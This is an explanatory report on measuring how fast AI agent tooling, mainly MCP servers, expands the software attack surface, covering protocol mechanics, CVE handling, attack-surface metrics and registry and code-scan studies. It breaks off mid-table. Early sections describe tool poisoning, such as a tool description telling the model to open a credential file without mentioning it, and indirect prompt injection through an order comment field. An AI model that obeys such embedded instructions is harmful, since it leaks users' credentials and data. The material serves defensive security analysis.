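# Measuring how fast agent tooling expands the software attack surface

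## Agents, tool servers and vulnerability records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other programs to read a file, query a database or send an email. Agent tooling consists of those programs (frameworks, tool servers, gateways and plug-ins) and the configuration that connects them. It has the same kinds of bugs as other software. It also has a weakness that most older software lacks, because a model decides what to do next by reading text that an attacker may have partly written.

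Academics and security firms have been counting pieces of this tooling, and the flaws in it, to measure how fast the part that attackers can reach is growing. Understanding their counts requires some knowledge of how an agent's request travels and what happens to a software flaw once someone finds it.

### One request, from the model to a database

Many of the counts concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that agents use to find and call tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, defines three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor or a chat program, and it coordinates the work with the language model. The host creates clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, data or prompts to the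 agent, and it may connect to a database, a folder of files or an outside service. The specification's first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build", which partly explains why there are so many.

Suppose an employee of an online shop asks an agent how many orders went out last week, and the orders sit in a database behind an MCP server. Under the current version of the protocol, the request runs roughly as follows:

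1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool the server returns a name, usually a description in plain language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool takes. One sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) has the name `execute_sql` and takes a region and a query in SQL, the standard database language.
2. The host merges the lists from all its connected servers into one, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains, and gives the model access to it.
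3. The model reads the descriptions together with the employee's question, picks `execute_sql` and writes a query.
4. The host may show the call to the employee for approval. The specification recommends that a human can always refuse a call, but does not make this a condition of using the protocol.
5. The client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server. The server logs in to the database with a credential it holds and runs the query.
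6. The result goes back into the text that the model reads, and the model answers the employee or calls another tool.

An attacker can attack this chain at several points. The most obvious is the network port, the numbered opening through which a server accepts connections. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by Censys, a company that scans the public internet, explains that when a server does not check who is calling, outsiders can list its tools, call them and sometimes read or change the data behind them. In the shop's case, a stranger could run `execute_sql` without going through an agent or exploiting a bug. Censys found public servers that advertised running arbitrary SQL directly, but it did not call the tools, so it cannot tell how many of those servers had real data behind them.

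Attackers can also target a tool's description. In *Exposed by Design*, a security test of public MCP servers, Padilla (2026) traces several classes of flaw to a design in which the model treats descriptions as trusted context. Whoever writes a description can therefore insert an instruction, such as to open a credential file before doing anything else and not mention it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The protocol's designers tried to isolate servers so that one server cannot see into another or read the whole conversation. But the host gives all the descriptions to the same model, so a sentence in a weather tool's description can influence how the model uses a database tool. A server may also change its tools over time, so a description that was harmless at installation may later become harmful.

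The Model Context Protocol documentation requires servers to validate every input, because a poorly written program can execute data as a command. Validation gives `execute_sql` only limited protection, because the tool's purpose is to run whatever query it receives. The real limit has to come from the database account's permissions. An attacker can also influence the tool's input without contacting the server. For example, a customer can write an instruction in the comment field of an order. When the model later reads the comment in a query result, its next tool call may do what the customer wanted. This is usually called indirect prompt injection.

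A thief who copies the stored database password may be able to access the database without going through the agent, the client or the server. Servers can also misuse credentials that belong to others. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes "token passthrough", in which a server accepts an access token (a digital pass) that another service issued and forwards it without checking it. The receiving service may then trust the request as if the server had validated it, and may attribute it to the wrong party in its logs. The specification forbids token passthrough.

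The last risk comes from whoever wrote the server and, if it runs on the user's own machine, from downloading it. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, a study of the public MCP registry, points out that a server installed from the registry can use the user's logins, read the user's files and reach whatever the user's machine can reach on the network. A malicious author can hide harmful code in the package or put a harmful command into the configuration that starts it. The official guidance requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command and wait for approval, which does little to protect a user who approves the command without reading it. The guidance recommends, but does not require, running the server in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few privileges.

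### Local and remote servers

How much each of these points matters depends on where the server runs. In the simplest local arrangement, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output. No network port is open, and Padilla notes that remote networks cannot reach such a server. The user's main risks are the package and whatever the model reads.

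A remote server is an independent process at a web address, and it typically serves many clients. Its users do not install its code, so only the operator has to trust the package. But the server listens on a port that the whole internet can often reach.

A server on someone's laptop can also use the web transport, in which case the specification recommends that it listen only on "localhost", the address a machine uses to connect to itself. If the developer sets it to listen on all network interfaces instead, other machines on the network can connect, and if it runs on a rented cloud machine, anyone on the internet may be able to. Even a server that listens only on localhost can be reached through DNS rebinding, in which a website the user visits gets the browser to send requests to the local server. The specification therefore requires servers to check where each web request comes from.

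The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require remote servers to check who is calling. Its *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization "OPTIONAL", and a separate passage says that servers on the web transport "SHOULD" authenticate all connections, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation. A server that supports authorization rejects requests without a token. The client then finds the authorization server, the user approves the access, and the client returns with a token. The MCP server must check that the token was issued for it and not for another service. Local subprocess servers do not use this process and take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts.

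There are good reasons to leave authentication optional. A subprocess that only its own client can talk to gains little from a login, and a public weather service has nothing to protect. So when a scan finds a server without a login, that server is not necessarily vulnerable. The trouble comes from the defaults around the protocol. Padilla observes that popular hosting platforms give each new server a public address but don't enforce authentication. The developer has to add the check, and the server still works if they forget.

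The protocol is also still changing. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a version that tightened several authorization rules and removed the opening handshake and sessions. Scanners that recognise servers by the old handshake may miss those that support only the new version. Removing sessions also removed the session identifier, which an attacker could steal, but servers that need to remember something between calls now issue a "handle", such as a shopping basket number. An attacker who guesses the handle can access another user's basket unless the server checks who owns it.

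### Frameworks, gateways and personal agents

MCP servers are only one part of agent tooling. LangChain is a framework, a code library for building agents and other applications around language models. Langflow lets people build similar workflows by connecting boxes on a screen, and runs them as a network service. LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's applications and many model providers, and commonly holds the company's keys for all of them. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on a user's machine, takes instructions through chat apps and can act on the user's files and accounts.

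Gateways and personal agents share the weak points of the database example, but in different proportions. An attacker who breaks into a gateway may get many credentials at once, while a personal agent reads messages from strangers and has access to its owner's accounts. The July 2026 version of MCP copies the requested tool's name into a header of the web request, so that a gateway can decide whether to allow the call without reading the contents. If the header and the contents named different tools, the server would run a tool that the gateway had not approved. A server that reads the contents must therefore reject any request in which the two names differ.

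### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose the shop's database server has a bug. One of its tools passes a text field to the operating system without checking it, so a caller can use the field to run commands on the machine. A researcher finds the bug while reading the source code. Maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software), AI systems and criminals also find such bugs, though criminals have no reason to tell anyone.

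The researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and usually keeps it secret for an agreed period while they write a fix. Padilla, for instance, used a 90-day embargo and the advisory system of GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code.

The flaw may then get an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE record, has a unique identifier assigned by an organisation called a CVE numbering authority. Large vendors generally assign identifiers for their own products, and *What is CVE?*, by the American vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, gives Microsoft and Red Hat as examples. A volunteer who wrote an MCP server is unlikely to be a numbering authority. In such cases, MITRE, an American non-profit, acts as the authority of last resort. MITRE prefers that the supplier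 request the identifier, but if the supplier is unwilling or does not respond, it will take the request from the discoverer, provided it finds the claim unique and valid.

The authority reserves an identifier, fills in the affected products, a description and references, and publishes the record. The authority can later update the record, mark it as disputed or reject it, according to the CVE Program's guide. MITRE finds that disputes are more common after publication than before, and that they can arise because the supplier had no process for handling security reports. A CVE record therefore shows that someone requested an identifier and an authority agreed to assign one, but it doesn't prove that a flaw exists. Many real problems never get a record. This can happen because nobody reports the bug, or because the fault lies in one operator's settings (an open port, a missing login) and not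 in the product.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. The score depends on factors such as whether attackers can strike over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much damage they can do. The same coding mistake can therefore score higher in a remote server than in a local one. The base score, which databases usually show, does not measure how likely an attack is.

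Enrichment means adding such scores, a machine-readable list of affected products and the type of weakness to a bare record. Companies use the product list to match new records automatically against the software they run. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) enriches records through its National Vulnerability Database. NIST narrowed this work on 15 April 2026. It now gives priority to flaws with known exploitation, software that the federal government uses, and "critical software", a legal category that includes programs with elevated privileges or control over access to data (The Hacker News, 2026). Everything else gets the label "Not Scheduled". NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The only score for a flaw in the shop's server may therefore come from the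 numbering authority, which can be the vendor of the flawed product.

Meanwhile the maintainers release a patched version, which protects nobody until someone installs it. The operator of a remote server can install it once for every user, but users of a local server each have to update their own copy, and some will forget they have one.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which lists flaws that it has evidence attackers have used. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a separate list. Criminals may use a flaw before it has a patch or a CVE number, or years after it has both. A leaked password doesn't need a CVE record, because the remedy is to cancel the password.

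Five indicators measure different parts of the problem. Registry censuses count published servers and estimate how many contain defects. Internet scans count exposed endpoints, the services that answer anyone who connects. CVE records count flaws that were found, reported and assigned a number. Searches of public code count leaked secrets such as keys and passwords. Exploitation lists and incident reports count attacks that somebody noticed and recorded.

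## What a count must show before it measures growth

Attack surface means all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system, take data from it or make it act. Nobody has a complete list of those points for agent tooling, so the five indicators measure attack surface indirectly, by counting things that are easier to see. An indicator could rise because the surface grew, because more people went looking or because somebody changed the counting rule.

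### Attack surface as a quantity

Michael Howard of Microsoft gave "attack surface" its technical sense in 2003 to compare versions of Windows. His relative attack surface quotient (RASQ) is a weighted count of the features of a running system that attackers tend to use. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, describes a version with 20 kinds of feature. An open network socket counts 1.0. A named pipe, another channel between programs, counts 0.8 because outsiders generally cannot reach it over the internet. A background service counts 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator privileges, for a maximum of 2.1.

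Howard and colleagues did not simply count bugs, because a bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and a count of security bulletins doesn't reflect how a particular machine is configured. RASQ scores change with configuration. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3 by default and 395.4 after the researchers applied a security checklist. The Windows 2000 score fell less, from 342.2 to 305.1. Code Red also did not infect locked-down machines, which is consistent with their lower scores, though some of the researchers' other support is anecdotal.

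Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later replaced the list of Windows features with a general scheme, published in full in 2011 as *An Attack Surface Metric*. Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Definitions*, reviewed 644 works that use the phrase and found that this was the paper they cited most often for a definition. The scheme covers methods (functions that outsiders can call), channels (the connections they call through) and data items (such as files they can read or write). Each item gets a ratio:

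damage potential ÷ attacker effort

Damage potential depends on factors such as the privileges a method runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. Adding the ratios of damage potential to effort within each category gives three totals, one each for methods, channels and data.

MCP fits this scheme fairly well. Tools are methods, and transports (the web connection or the local input and output streams) are channels. Resources are data items, since *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes them as the interface through which servers expose data. Tool descriptions fit badly because the damage a poisoned one can do depends on the agent's other tools.

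Suppose that ten servers each offer one tool that reports the weather, and an eleventh offers a tool that runs any shell command (an instruction to the operating system). All eleven accept web connections, and none offers resources. An analyst assigns a damage potential of 1 to the weather tool, 40 to the shell tool and 1 to each web connection. Attacking a server takes an effort of 1 if it requires no login and 5 if it does.

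| | Tools | Transports | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weather servers, no login | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One shell server, no login | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| One shell server, login required | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

A plain count makes the ten weather servers together ten times as important as the shell server, while the weighted sum makes the shell server twice as important as all ten until its operator adds a login. The weighted result depends on the analyst's choice of 40, and any value below 19 would have ranked the weather servers higher.

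The shell server is a realistic case, since Padilla counted 687 tool instances that offered shell execution without access controls. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that would help find such tools before anyone deploys them. It matches patterns in a server's code to categories such as command execution and file writing. An analyst can use these categories, but still has to decide how much weight to give a tool that writes files relative to one that offers shell execution.

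The mix of tools also changes over time. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public MCP tools by whether they read data, reason about it or change something in the outside world. The last group, which Stein calls action tools, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured usage by downloads, which were available for 3,854 servers, and a download does not show that an agent called the tool. If the shift is real, the average tool in use can do more damage than in 2024, and a plain count of servers understates the growth of the attack surface.

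### Stock and flow

Attack surface is a stock, measured at a given moment, like the number of MCP servers that respond today, while disclosures are a flow, counted over a period, like the flaws researchers disclosed in May. The two can move in opposite directions. A company that audits its old servers before shutting them down may report dozens of flaws in the same month that its attack surface shrinks.

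A stock can also hold steady while many of the individual servers in it change. In Padilla's measurements, 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared by the next run, about 72 hours later, though some may just have been offline at the time. With turnover anywhere near this rate, a census that counts every server seen in a month will be well above the number exposed on any one day.

Running totals can also hide a slowdown. The number of CVE records ever published hardly ever falls, and neither does the number of entries in a registry that seldom deletes anything, so a chart of either will climb even in a year when additions are slowing.

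### Why disclosures can double when the surface does not

The number of flaws disclosed in a period is the product of three things:

D = S × d × p

S is the number of software components, d is the average number of flaws in each, and p is the chance that somebody finds and records a given flaw during the period. S × d is therefore the stock of flaws waiting in the code, and p is the fraction that comes to light. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

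ln(D₂/D₁) = ln(S₂/S₁) + ln(d₂/d₁) + ln(p₂/p₁)

Suppose that disclosures double between January and July while the number of components grows by 20% and their quality stays the same.

| | January | July | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components (S) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Flaws per component (d) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance of disclosure per month (p) | 5% | 8.3% | 1.67 | 0.51 |
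| Disclosed flaws per month (D) | 100 | 200 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

The new components account for about a quarter of the growth (0.18 of 0.69), and better searching accounts for the rest. The bottom row alone doesn't show this. The same doubling could come from worse code, with d rising to 3.3 and p unchanged. It could even come from a shrinking surface, since 800 components with two flaws each and a 12.5% chance of disclosure also give 200.

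The Firefox browser is close to a pure case of rising p, because S is a single product. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox releases fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. In between, Mozilla had built a system in which AI models look for bugs and write test cases to prove them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release. The browser did not become fourteen times larger in those few months, and some of the bugs, including a 15-year-old one and a 20-year-old one, already existed when Mozilla was fixing 20 to 30 a month. Because Mozilla fixed what it found, Firefox probably had fewer flaws after its record month for disclosures than before.

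The same post shows how much a count depends on its unit. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, and 316 of those fixed in that release went into just three CVE records. The Linux kernel project, by contrast, began issuing CVEs in large numbers after it became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024. *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Coopersmith, 2024) relayed the project's own warning to expect a "seemingly large number of CVEs". TuxCare's *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024) reports that the team issued more than 1,100 in May 2024 alone, mostly for trivial bug fixes. TuxCare sells Linux patching, which gives it a reason to emphasize the increase, but the project itself had announced the change, and the kernel had not suddenly become more dangerous.

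One database may give ten vulnerabilities a single identifier while another gives each its own, a problem Christey and Martin (2013) call abstraction bias in *Buying Into the Bias*. If a study counts records instead of flaws, the formula needs a fourth factor, the number of records per disclosed flaw. For Mozilla's three grouped records, that factor was about 0.01.

Christey and Martin each maintained a large vulnerability database and saw individual researchers change the statistics. In August 2008, one researcher with a simple method for finding symlink flaws (mistakes in handling files that point to other files) caused a spike that stood out across ten years of data. A prominent researcher of industrial control systems stopped publishing details to give a new business an advantage, which lowers the count without making any control system safer. Agent tooling is a young field, and a few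 teams with scanners could change its counts in the same way.

The three factors also affect one another. Popular software attracts researchers, so p tends to rise with S, while fixes reduce d. Two teams that search the same servers independently could, in principle, estimate p separately. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first team found 30 of the second team's 50, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. But if both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too low.

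### Doubling times

Reports on fast-growing technology often give a doubling time. If a count rises from N₁ to N₂ over a time t, the doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(N₂/N₁)

In the example above, where the counts are six months apart, disclosures double every six months and components about every 23 months. Reporting the disclosure figure as the growth of the attack surface would make that growth look almost four times as fast as it was.

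Two counts can measure growth only if they come from the same instrument, with the same definition and stable coverage. If a scanner finds 40% of a fixed population of 1,000 servers at first and 60% six months later, the count rises from 400 to 600, which implies a doubling time of about ten months even though the population hasn't grown. New scanners often take a while to reach full coverage, and this affected Censys's early counts of MCP servers.

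Doubling times calculated from small changes are very unreliable, even when the method is sound. Growth from 1,000 to 1,050 in a month means a doubling time of 14 months. If each count could be off by 3% in either direction, the true doubling time might be as short as six months, or the population might be shrinking. The formula also gives only the average pace between two dates, not a forecast.

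### Five tests for an indicator

A count is better evidence of growth if it has a fixed denominator, a constant method, measured precision, a comparison group and some link to harm. Few counts of agent software have all five.

A count's denominator is the quantity it should be divided by. Jardine (2018), in *Mind the denominator*, points out that crime statisticians routinely adjust for population, while many security figures are raw counts of bad things on a growing internet. Such counts often make security look worse than it is. Geer makes the same argument in *For Good Measure*, but he takes it from an earlier paper of Jardine's, so the two sources are one line of evidence. The number of sensors also matters, because more sensors will record more attacks.

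Dividing the number of flaws by the number of servers can also hide growth. If the number of MCP servers triples while the flaws in them double, flaws per server fall by a third, but attackers have twice as many flaws to choose from. The rate is useful for deciding whether to install a typical server, but measuring how fast the attack surface is growing requires the total. A study should use the same denominator throughout.

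A constant method uses the same search, the same rules for what counts and the same rules for grouping. If researchers improve the method, they can run the old and new versions side by side for a while and report the difference. The Linux kernel figures from before and after February 2024 need this kind of adjustment before anyone fits a trend across them.

Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are real. Suppose a scanner flags 1,000 servers, and a manual check of a random hundred confirms 40. The best estimate is then 400 flawed servers. If next year's version flags 2,000 and the check confirms only 20 in a hundred, the estimate is still 400. Mozilla's early AI code audits, which used models such as GPT-4, produced too many false positives to be practical on a large scale. Its later system had to demonstrate each bug with a reproducible test.

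A count of flaws in agent frameworks needs a comparison group, such as ordinary web frameworks of similar age and popularity. AI-assisted searching has pushed up vulnerability counts for software in general, so a rise in agent frameworks means more if the comparison group did not see the same rise. Subtracting one logarithmic growth rate from the other cancels the increase in search effort, provided it was equal for both, which is doubtful when researchers are drawn to whatever is new. Without any comparison, even a large change is hard to interpret. *Counting the Costs* (Scott, 2025) gives the example of American operations against ransomware gangs, which became more frequent while Microsoft's figures for ransomware attacks nearly tripled in late 2024. The operations may have been useless, or attacks might have quadrupled without them.

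The hardest thing for a count to show is a link to harm. Scott separates the attributes of a digital system, such as how many vulnerabilities it has, from outcomes such as financial losses, outages and injuries. Scott argues that a vulnerability count gives policymakers a vague blend of bad design and successful detection (in other words, D mixes d and p), and wants governments to measure harm instead. But harm data arrive late and with large gaps, because some victims never notice an attack and others don't report it. Flaws are also only loosely linked to harm. Mozilla rates most of the 271 bugs as high severity, but says that a single such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, and it generally does not check whether an attacker could use one in practice.

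### The objection to a single number

Many specialists would say, with good reason, that no single number can capture an attack surface. In the review by Theisen and colleagues, 71% of works used the phrase without defining it or citing a definition, and the rest included 48 different definitions. Some of these conflict. Fixing every bug in a server would eliminate its attack surface if the surface consists of reachable vulnerabilities, but would not shrink it if the surface consists of features open to attack.

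Howard and colleagues raised the problem against their own score, RASQ. They wrote that adding sockets to user accounts mixes units, so it does not "type check" (a programming term for checking that values are of compatible kinds). A system with many open sockets and no weak accounts can score the same as one with many weak accounts and no open sockets, though an attacker would approach them quite differently. They also warned against using RASQ to compare Windows with Linux, and comparing a personal agent with a model gateway seems at least as bad.

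Sums also miss how an agent's tools combine. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter malicious instructions if it has tools that read the open web. It can carry out those instructions only if it also has tools that act. A web reader and an email sender add the same amount to the total whether one agent has both or two agents have one each, but only an agent with both can read a malicious page and then send out its owner's files.

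A figure such as "the agent attack surface is 41" would not mean much, but measuring growth does not require a meaningful absolute figure. If tools grew by 20%, transports by 10% and resources by 5%, then any weighted sum of the three grew by between 5% and 20%, as long as the weights were positive and stayed the same. The choice of weights can change the direction of the total only when some counts rise and others fall. Howard and colleagues similarly advise starting with what is countable and using the numbers for relative comparisons. Scott adds that people still argue over the statistics used in economics and public health, which does not make those statistics useless.

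Indicators that rise together are good evidence of growth only if they don't all share the same error. Counts of CVE records and leaked credentials both depend on how hard people look, so both could rise during a year of intense searching even if the attack surface did not grow. The number of servers in a registry and the number of open ports that an unchanged scanner finds do not depend on how hard people look for flaws. A rise in both is therefore better evidence of a growing surface than a rise in two counts of reported flaws.

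## Censuses of tool registries and source code

A registry is a public directory where users find and install tool servers. Anyone can count its entries without contacting a running server, and many entries link to source code that researchers can download and search for flaws. Registry counts come closest to measuring S, the number of components, and source-code studies come closest to measuring d, the number of flaws in each component. Both kinds of study depend on what an entry represents.

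### What a listing represents

MCP has many competing directories. One of them, MCP.so, listed 4,774 servers on 27 March 2025, four months after the protocol's release, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six markets for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found that MCP.so listed 16,646 by September. They removed placeholder repositories, unmodified copies of other projects, boilerplate templates and projects with no changes in the past 12 months. This left 8,401 valid projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients) out of 17,313 entries. More than half of the listed servers had little or no value, and in one directory, MCP Market, only 26.4% passed.

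When Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand, they found that the filter had identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. They also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which is odd because the filter should have removed them and MCP was less than a year old. The number of distinct servers is uncertain. The six markets list 47,426 servers in total, and the study counts only 16,950 distinct ones, but its figures on overlap between markets imply much less duplication.

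In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that install from npm, a large package directory, and tried to start each one once. Of these, 48.8% started and answered, 13.3% needed credentials, and 37.5% failed for other reasons. The 48.8% is a minimum, since a second attempt might have started a few more. On a hand-picked list of 24 reference and popular servers, 66.7% passed the same test, so studies that choose well-known servers will overstate how much of the registry works.

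Dead listings can still be dangerous. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 entries from six registries in mid-2025. They found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again, and 304 that pointed to the old names of renamed accounts. An attacker who claimed such a name could put a malicious server behind an existing listing. Researchers who discard dead entries from a census will miss this part of the attack surface.

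### How fast the official registry is growing

The agency Digital Applied queried the official MCP registry and counted 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026 (*MCP Adoption Statistics 2026*, 2026). This count covers only the latest version of each server. With older versions included, the registry held 28,959 records. Kumar, who writes for a company that sells security training, quotes the lower figure in *MCP Security Statistics 2026*.

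In August, Kraishan found 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. The figures to compare are 9,652 and 21,643, which both count each server once. Kraishan doesn't give the day, so between 69 and 99 days separate the two counts:

T = 69 × ln 2 ÷ ln(21,643/9,652) ≈ 59 days, or 85 days if the later count dates from 31 August

The registry therefore doubled in two to three months. Mistakenly comparing 9,652 servers with 72,606 version records would give a doubling time of about one month.

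Digital Applied gave some reason to distrust the May figure a day later, when it published another page that put the official registry at about 2,000 servers. But the higher number agrees well with academic counts. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and had recorded 12,193 servers by mid-June. Projecting backwards at the registry's growth rate over the following month gives about 10,000 for 24 May. Afsar swept the whole registry twice, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, took a snapshot in October.

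| Date in 2026 | Servers | Source | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | 9,652 | Digital Applied | |
| 14 July | 16,548 | Afsar | 66 days |
| 28 July | 18,966 | Bharti | 71 days |
| 22 August | 24,135 | Afsar | 72 days |
| 24 October | 49,562 | Wang and colleagues | 61 days |

The counting rules differ slightly, as Bharti counts only active servers and the October total includes some inactive ones. Bharti's first observation, 3,510 servers on 30 April, does not fit the series because it would mean the registry nearly tripled in 24 days. Incomplete early data collection might explain this.

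Afsar's August sweep found 13,228 servers with a remote address, and Wang and colleagues found 31,326 usable remote addresses in October. If both counts are right, about 58% of the remote servers in October were new. Publication dates offer a separate check on that estimate. Wang and colleagues drew a random panel of 1,000 from the October group and could trace the history of 991, of which 581 (59%) had first appeared after late August.

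The official registry is doubling about every two months, but the total number of MCP servers may not be growing that fast. The registry's oldest records date from September 2025, almost a year after the protocol came out, so some of the growth consists of existing servers getting listed. Older directories have grown more slowly. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives 17,858 entries for MCP.so, only 7% more than Guo and colleagues found a year earlier, though MCP Market roughly doubled over the same period, to 30,136.

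Between Afsar's two sweeps, the number of servers that run only remotely grew by 70%, while the number that users install grew by 26%. Remote-only servers are harder to study from source code because their operators may not publish the code, or may run code that differs from the published version.

### Listings and use

Most listed servers have few visible users. Kraishan found that the median server has one GitHub star, which users give to bookmark a project, and that 7,156 of the 14,353 servers with available code have none. Stars are a rough measure because people can use a server, particularly a remote one, without visiting its repository. Still, if half the new entries have no users, counting entries greatly overstates how much a doubling of the registry adds to the attack surface.

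Usage has also grown, apparently faster than listings. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP reached 98 times their January level by August, doubling about once a month. The foundation hosts the protocol and benefits from its success, and it does not give the January level, which may have been low. The figure also doesn't show which servers received the calls. If a few large companies' servers handled most of them, traffic could have grown this much without making the thousands of one-star projects more attractive to attackers.

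### How many servers have flaws

Five studies have searched large collections of MCP source code for vulnerabilities, and they disagree widely.

| Study | Servers or repositories searched | Share with flaws | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% | Automated code analysis |
| Li and Gao | about 31,000 | 2.7% | Automated rules, 41 servers checked by hand |
| Oliveira and Fiser | over 19,000 | 3.1% to 8.6% (estimate) | AI review, 438 findings checked by hand |
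| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | at most 0.27% | Working attack on a test copy |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 7.6% (high severity only) | Automated rules, corrected for measured errors |

Hasan and colleagues studied open-source MCP servers as they stood in March 2025. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports that only 583 of the repositories passed a filter for serious projects with at least ten stars. The team found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers, and Kumar adds that it also found signs of tool poisoning in about 5.5%.

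Li and Gao looked for code flaws in four of the six registries and found 833 vulnerable servers. That is 2.7% of the about 31,000 entries from which their program could extract tools, with rates ranging from 1.2% in MCP Store to 4.4% in MCP.so. The 833 servers are also 1.2% of all 67,057 entries, but that total includes the two registries they did not check for code flaws. They checked 41 flagged servers by hand, and 37 had a real flaw. All 41 came from MCP.so, so the precision in the other three registries is unknown.

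*Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser's study for Trend Micro, used AI models to review the code for vulnerabilities. Trend Micro is a security company that sells protection against such flaws. A first AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. From a random sample of 2,287 of those, a stricter agent kept 438, and human reviewers confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

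The researchers then multiplied 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to get about 770, and widened this to a range of 600 to 1,650 to allow for errors. But the 4.1% is a share of reported vulnerabilities, so it should be multiplied by the 15,000 reports from which the sample came, which gives about 610 exploitable flaws. The number of affected repositories should be lower still, since the 93 confirmed flaws were apparently in 68 repositories. They got the top of their range by assuming that the stricter agent missed 40% of the real flaws, but they didn't measure how many it missed or how many the first agent overlooked.

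Oliveira and Fiser found signs of AI-written code in 42.6% of the repositories with confirmed flaws, compared with their estimate of at least 20% overall. If AI-written servers are more likely to have flaws, d could rise as more developers use AI. But the signs include emoji in the code and large numbers of error-handling blocks, and a larger repository has more room for both these signs and flaws. Kraishan found that code size was one of the strongest predictors of a high-severity finding.

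*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest standard of proof. Its system traces how input could reach a dangerous operation in the code, then has an agent attack an isolated copy of the server, and reports a flaw only if the attack works. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, and 67 had received CVE identifiers by publication. The rate is low partly because the system looks for only three types of flaw, ignores missing logins, and does not count tools meant to run shell commands as flaws. It also has to start each server, and Afsar's results suggest that many won't start.

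These definitions explain much of the disagreement. About nine-tenths of Kraishan's 7.6% are servers whose code appears to leave them open to the network without a login. Neither Oliveira and Fiser nor Sun and colleagues included this category, and without it Kraishan's figure falls to about 0.7%.

Some security companies publish far higher numbers. Kumar writes that scans repeatedly find exploitable flaws in 30% to 82% of public servers. The 82% comes from Endor Labs and, as Kumar notes later, is the share of 2,614 servers that use file operations "prone to path traversal". Such operations can let an attacker escape the intended folder if the developer forgot a check, but many developers will have included it.

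Scanner errors can also inflate the numbers. Sun and colleagues ran two existing scanners on 130 servers with no known flaws of the relevant kind, and the scanners flagged 24.6% and 43.1% of them. If 27 of 1,000 servers were flawed, the scanner with the lower false-alarm rate would raise about 240 false alarms. Someone who published its raw output could report that a quarter of the servers are vulnerable.

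### Correcting for a scanner's mistakes

Kraishan measured these errors and adjusted for them. Kraishan found usable GitHub code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry. A scanner searched up to 40 files per repository for 31 text patterns in eight classes and flagged 2,183 servers. Kraishan then labelled 414 items by hand: 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any, and 120 files with no findings.

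Take command injection, in which a server passes outside input to the operating system as a command. The scanner flagged 152 servers, or 1.06%. Only 7 of the 42 findings that Kraishan checked were real, so the precision is 7/42, or about 0.17. The corrected estimate is

152 × 0.17 ≈ 25 servers, or 0.18% of 14,353

With only 42 findings checked, the true precision could plausibly range from 0.08 to 0.31, so the corrected rate could range from 0.09% to 0.32%.

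| Class of weakness | Flagged | Precision | After correction |
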